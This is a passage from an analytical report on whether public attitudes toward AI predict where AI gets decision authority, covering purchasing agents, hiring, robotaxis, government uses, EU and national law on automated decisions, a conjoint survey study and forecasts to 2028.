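Even the link between attitudes toward a technology and its use can weaken as the technology becomes routine. In 2026, Gallup found that 47 percent of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI does more harm than good, up from 36 percent a year earlier, although young people were adopting it. People may use a tool for school or work because others do, whatever they think of its effects on society.

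### Agents that buy things and send messages

Unlike a chatbot, which only gives advice, a personal agent acts for its user. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive subscriptions and on 2 December opened them to customers paying $20 a month. If the user does not approve each purchase, the purchasing is fully automated in the strict sense.

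The United States and Canada are an early market for AI agents and among the countries most wary of AI. More than 10 million people there set up accounts for Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Canada had the lowest trust in ChatGPT of the 22 countries, and Google reports that only 33 percent of Americans are more excited than concerned about AI.

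A product that people choose for themselves does not need majority support. Ten million people are under 3 percent of the two countries' combined population. If 80 percent of Americans refused to let software spend their money, the remaining 20 percent would still be a market of nearly 70 million. Companies have reason to start with that minority rather than with a more enthusiastic public elsewhere, because North Americans have high incomes and many online accounts for an agent to use, and the companies are based there.

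Some of the 10 million may have tried Muse once, and others may let it draft messages but never send them, so having an account doesn't necessarily mean delegating to it. How much authority users give an agent probably depends heavily on whether it asks before paying. In Bambauer and Risch's experiment, the decision-maker people were first assigned shifted their choice by 20 points, so a company's default setting could matter more than the difference between two countries' attitudes.

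### Organisations that decide about other people

Job applicants cannot opt out of screening software the way shoppers can ignore an AI agent. The Eurobarometer survey nevertheless suggests a loose connection between what people approve of and what employers use. Across the five workplace uses for which it measured both approval and adoption, the rank correlation is about 0.7. Five uses are too few for a firm result, and employers may like safety technology for the same reasons workers do.

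Danes seem to accept machines more readily in private organisations than in public ones. Lucau and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy PwC in which 40 percent were comfortable with AI recommendations in job applications and customer service, but only 15 percent in law and the handling of public cases. Deployment follows the same order, but this may be due more to law than to comfort, since recruiters can buy software without a legal mandate while a public authority usually needs one.

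### Driverless cars

Robotaxis involve all three kinds of choice. A passenger opts in, a company decides where to run the cars, and the authorities must permit the service. Other road users share the risk without choosing to.

AAA, the American motoring association, reported that 78 percent of American drivers were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car in early 2017. The share was 54 percent in 2021, jumped to 68 percent in 2023 and was still 61 percent in 2025, when only 13 percent said they would trust the car. Waymo nevertheless opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and it grew from about 10,000 paid rides a week in mid-2023 to 250,000 in spring 2025, while fear remained above its 2021 level. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

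In an online survey in six countries, Schoettle and Sivak (2014) found that 87 percent of Chinese respondents had a positive opinion of self-driving vehicles, compared with 56 percent of Americans. Yet the Chinese company Baidu began charging for rides without anyone at the wheel only in August 2022, in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. In autumn 2025 it reported 250,000 such rides a week, a level Waymo had reached that spring. The two countries that lead in robotaxis therefore have very different attitudes, but both have large companies that developed the technology and local authorities willing to let them test it on public roads.

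India is the clearest counterexample to the idea that attitudes predict where AI gets authority first. In the same 2014 survey, 84 percent of Indian respondents were positive about driverless cars, but in 2023 the transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said he would never allow them because they would put the country's many drivers out of work.

Incidents affect permission to operate more directly than average public opinion does. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks and accused the company of withholding information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Waymo continued to operate in the same city, so the public's general fear of driverless cars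 cannot explain why Cruise lost its permits.

Waymo later faced a narrower restriction. On 11 November 2026, Fortune reports, California barred its cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide but continued on city streets. Its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. This good average record did not protect the cars' authority to drive on freeways after they made mistakes that look inexplicable because a careful human would rarely make them.

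### Governments

The OECD's collection of 200 government uses of AI gives some support to the idea that governments deploy AI first where the public accepts it. Public services, where people are most confident about AI, come first, followed by civic participation, the administration of justice, and law enforcement and disaster management. The OECD suggests that governments have partly concentrated on areas the public supports. It also identified public resistance as a potential challenge in almost half the cases, so officials seem to consider public opinion.

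However, justice ranks third even though only 35 percent of people expect fair treatment from government AI. The count also gives every project equal weight, so a chatbot that gives opening hours counts as much as software that refuses a benefit. The OECD's examples include a French platform that helps officials respond to public feedback but leaves final decisions to them. Such projects give AI hardly any authority, so they are little evidence of where people would let it decide.

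More than 40 percent of Estonians have low confidence in government AI, yet Estonia has an AI assistant for public services and issues enforceable payment orders that algorithms prepare. Public attitudes are a less likely reason for its lead in automation than its decades of digital records and services, which let software check a claim without a clerk. Korea also has a capable digital state, but its people are much more optimistic about AI, so digital capacity can exist with or without public optimism.

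Officials can also bring in AI without any public decision. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) found that 62 percent of the South African public-sector workers it surveyed used AI that supports decisions. The samples were not representative, but even if the true figure were much lower, AI would still influence official decisions in a country where only about 23 percent of working-age people use generative AI.

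### Legal limits on automated decisions

The law mostly determines how much a human has to do. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which EU job applicants can invoke against fully automated decisions, covers any such decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

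An employer or bank cannot always avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a recruiter who nearly always follows a software ranking.

National law limits which decisions public authorities can automate. Since 2017, German authorities may issue a fully automated administrative decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion. This rule favours automating standard cases, such as tax assessments, and excludes cases in which an official has to weigh competing interests.

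The EU's AI Act adds duties instead of a general ban. Its high-risk category includes AI for recruitment, access to public benefits, policing and assisting judges. Among other things, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and organisations that use them must assign trained people to do so. The Act does not require a person to decide each case. Lawmakers have postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

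| Place | General rule on significant automated decisions |
|---|---|
| EU | Prohibited with three exceptions, under Article 22 |
| United Kingdom | Mostly allowed since a 2025 reform if the organisation offers safeguards, with stricter limits for sensitive data |
| China | People can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means |
| United States | No general federal rule, but some limits in particular fields, such as a Californian law that reserves medical refusals by health insurers for clinicians |

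These rules do not match public attitudes well. In the EU, 74 percent think it important to prohibit fully automated decisions at work, yet lawmakers delayed the high-risk duties. The British are among the most sceptical about government AI in the OECD's survey, but their parliament loosened the rule on automated decisions. People in China fear AI comparatively little, yet the law there gives them a right to refuse fully automated decisions. Legislators also respond to companies, trading partners and one another, and many countries have copied parts of the GDPR.

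### Which algorithms people would ban

Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, directly tested what people want from such rules. In a 2019 conjoint experiment, 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Chile, India and China each saw five pairs of algorithms and chose which one in each pair the government should prohibit. The algorithms' features varied at random, so the study could estimate how each feature affected people's choices.

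The algorithms differed in seven ways, including their effect on jobs, their use of personal data and whether they discriminated. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that respondents would ban an algorithm, compared with one that lacked it. "ns" means not significant at the 5 percent level.

| Feature | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
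| High risk of unemployment for people like the respondent | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7 (ns) |
| Collects data without consent | +22 | +14 | about 0 (ns) | +9 (ns) | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4 (ns) | +2 (ns) |

The article gives −3 for data collection in Chile, but the 22-point difference it gives from Germany implies 0. India's unemployment figure refers to a "somewhat high" risk.

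People in all five countries reacted similarly to jobs but differed more in their reactions to privacy and discrimination. Ehret takes this as some support for the idea that people in richer countries care more about ethical features. Five countries are too few to establish that, and the samples averaged fewer than 200 people. The Indian sample was mostly urban, educated and male. Respondents also had to ban one algorithm in each pair, so the results do not show how many would have banned neither.

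The field in which the algorithm worked, such as factories or the justice system, had no significant effect once respondents knew the algorithm's other features. This suggests that some of the differences between fields in ordinary surveys come from what people assume about jobs, fairness or data in each one. Laws again do not closely match national preferences. Chileans did not mind data collection without consent in 2019, but in 2024 Chile passed a data protection law modelled on the GDPR.

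### Rival predictors

AI capability explains when deployment becomes possible better than where it happens, because companies in most countries can buy similar models. Language is an exception, and Microsoft partly attributes rapid growth in Asia to better performance in local languages. Microsoft also cites positive sentiment in Thailand and Turkey, but this explanation is weakened by similar or faster growth in less optimistic countries. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI grew by 36 percent in Thailand, 43 percent in South Korea and 34 percent in Japan, although South Koreans and Japanese were much less optimistic than Thais in the Ipsos survey. The share rose by about 11 percentage points in South Korea and about 3 in Thailand.

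Lower costs are a motive almost everywhere, so they are of little use in predicting which country will give AI authority first, though they are a better guide to which organisations will adopt it. An employer with 400 applications or an arbitration body with expensive hearings saves a lot on each decision and does not need the public's approval. Staff shortages create a similar motive, and Utah cited them when it let a chatbot renew prescriptions. But the countries with the worst shortages often lack the digital records, payment systems or regulator needed to deploy AI.

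The single factor that fits the most cases is who suffers from the AI's errors. AI gets authority early when the organisation that installs it saves money and somebody else suffers most of its mistakes, as in hiring. It also does so when errors are small or reversible, as with an uncontested payment order, or when the person at risk chose to take that risk, as with a shopping agent. Where an error is serious and visible, the authorities keep a human in charge or withdraw permission quickly. This explanation came after the cases were known, and nobody has tested it on new ones. A regulator's willingness to give permission is also hard to measure separately from what it later permits.

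Attitudes do match deployment in one respect. Most people in every country Kaiser and colleagues studied preferred a human, and most institutions that use AI for serious decisions still require a person's approval. Professional liability and the law would produce the same arrangement even if the public were indifferent. Opinion may have more influence after a scandal, when politicians have to respond to public anger, than before deployment.

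A national average may also be the wrong measure of opinion. *Conditional Values* (2026) used provisional World Values Survey data from 24 countries and found that general optimism about science and technology best predicted whether people thought AI was good for humanity. However, this link and others were stronger in some social groups than in others. The opinions of doctors, judges or passengers may therefore predict AI deployment in their own field better than national opinion does.

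Attitudes are still worth tracking, since a gap between public opinion and deployment could later lead to protests or bans. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries, although worry was high in the West, which has the newest agents and many of the robotaxis.

### Forecasts to the end of 2028

The percentages are judgments based on the cases above, since there are too few past deployments to estimate them statistically.

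| Domain | Type of country | Forecast | Main reason | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal agents | Rich and wary | A larger share of adults in the US and Canada than in India lets agents make purchases | Income and connected accounts matter more than trust, and a willing minority is enough | 75% | Comparable, nationally representative data that put India ahead |
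| Driverless taxis | Home of a major developer | The US and China still provide most of the world's driverless rides | Their companies have the fleets and the permits | 85% | Other countries together provide more than half |
| Hiring | Rich, without a general limit on automated decisions | Automatic rejection without human review is more common in the US than in the EU | Employers choose, and EU law raises the risk of doing so | 65% | Comparable employer surveys that find it as common in the EU |
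| Medicine | Short of appointments, with a regulator that can waive licensing rules | At least three jurisdictions besides Utah allow routine prescription renewals without prior review by a clinician | Renewals are cheap to automate and patients can usually reverse the error | 70% | Fewer than three do |
| Courts | Highly digital | Automated orders spread for uncontested claims, but no democracy lets AI alone convict a defendant in a contested criminal trial | Debtors can object to an order, while a wrongful conviction is grave and visible | 95% for the criminal part, 70% for the rest | One such conviction, or no additional country with automated orders |
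| Public administration | OECD members | Countries more optimistic about government AI in 2025 do not automate more types of decision | Legal authority and good records matter more | 65% | A rank correlation above 0.5 between optimism and the number of fully automated decision types |
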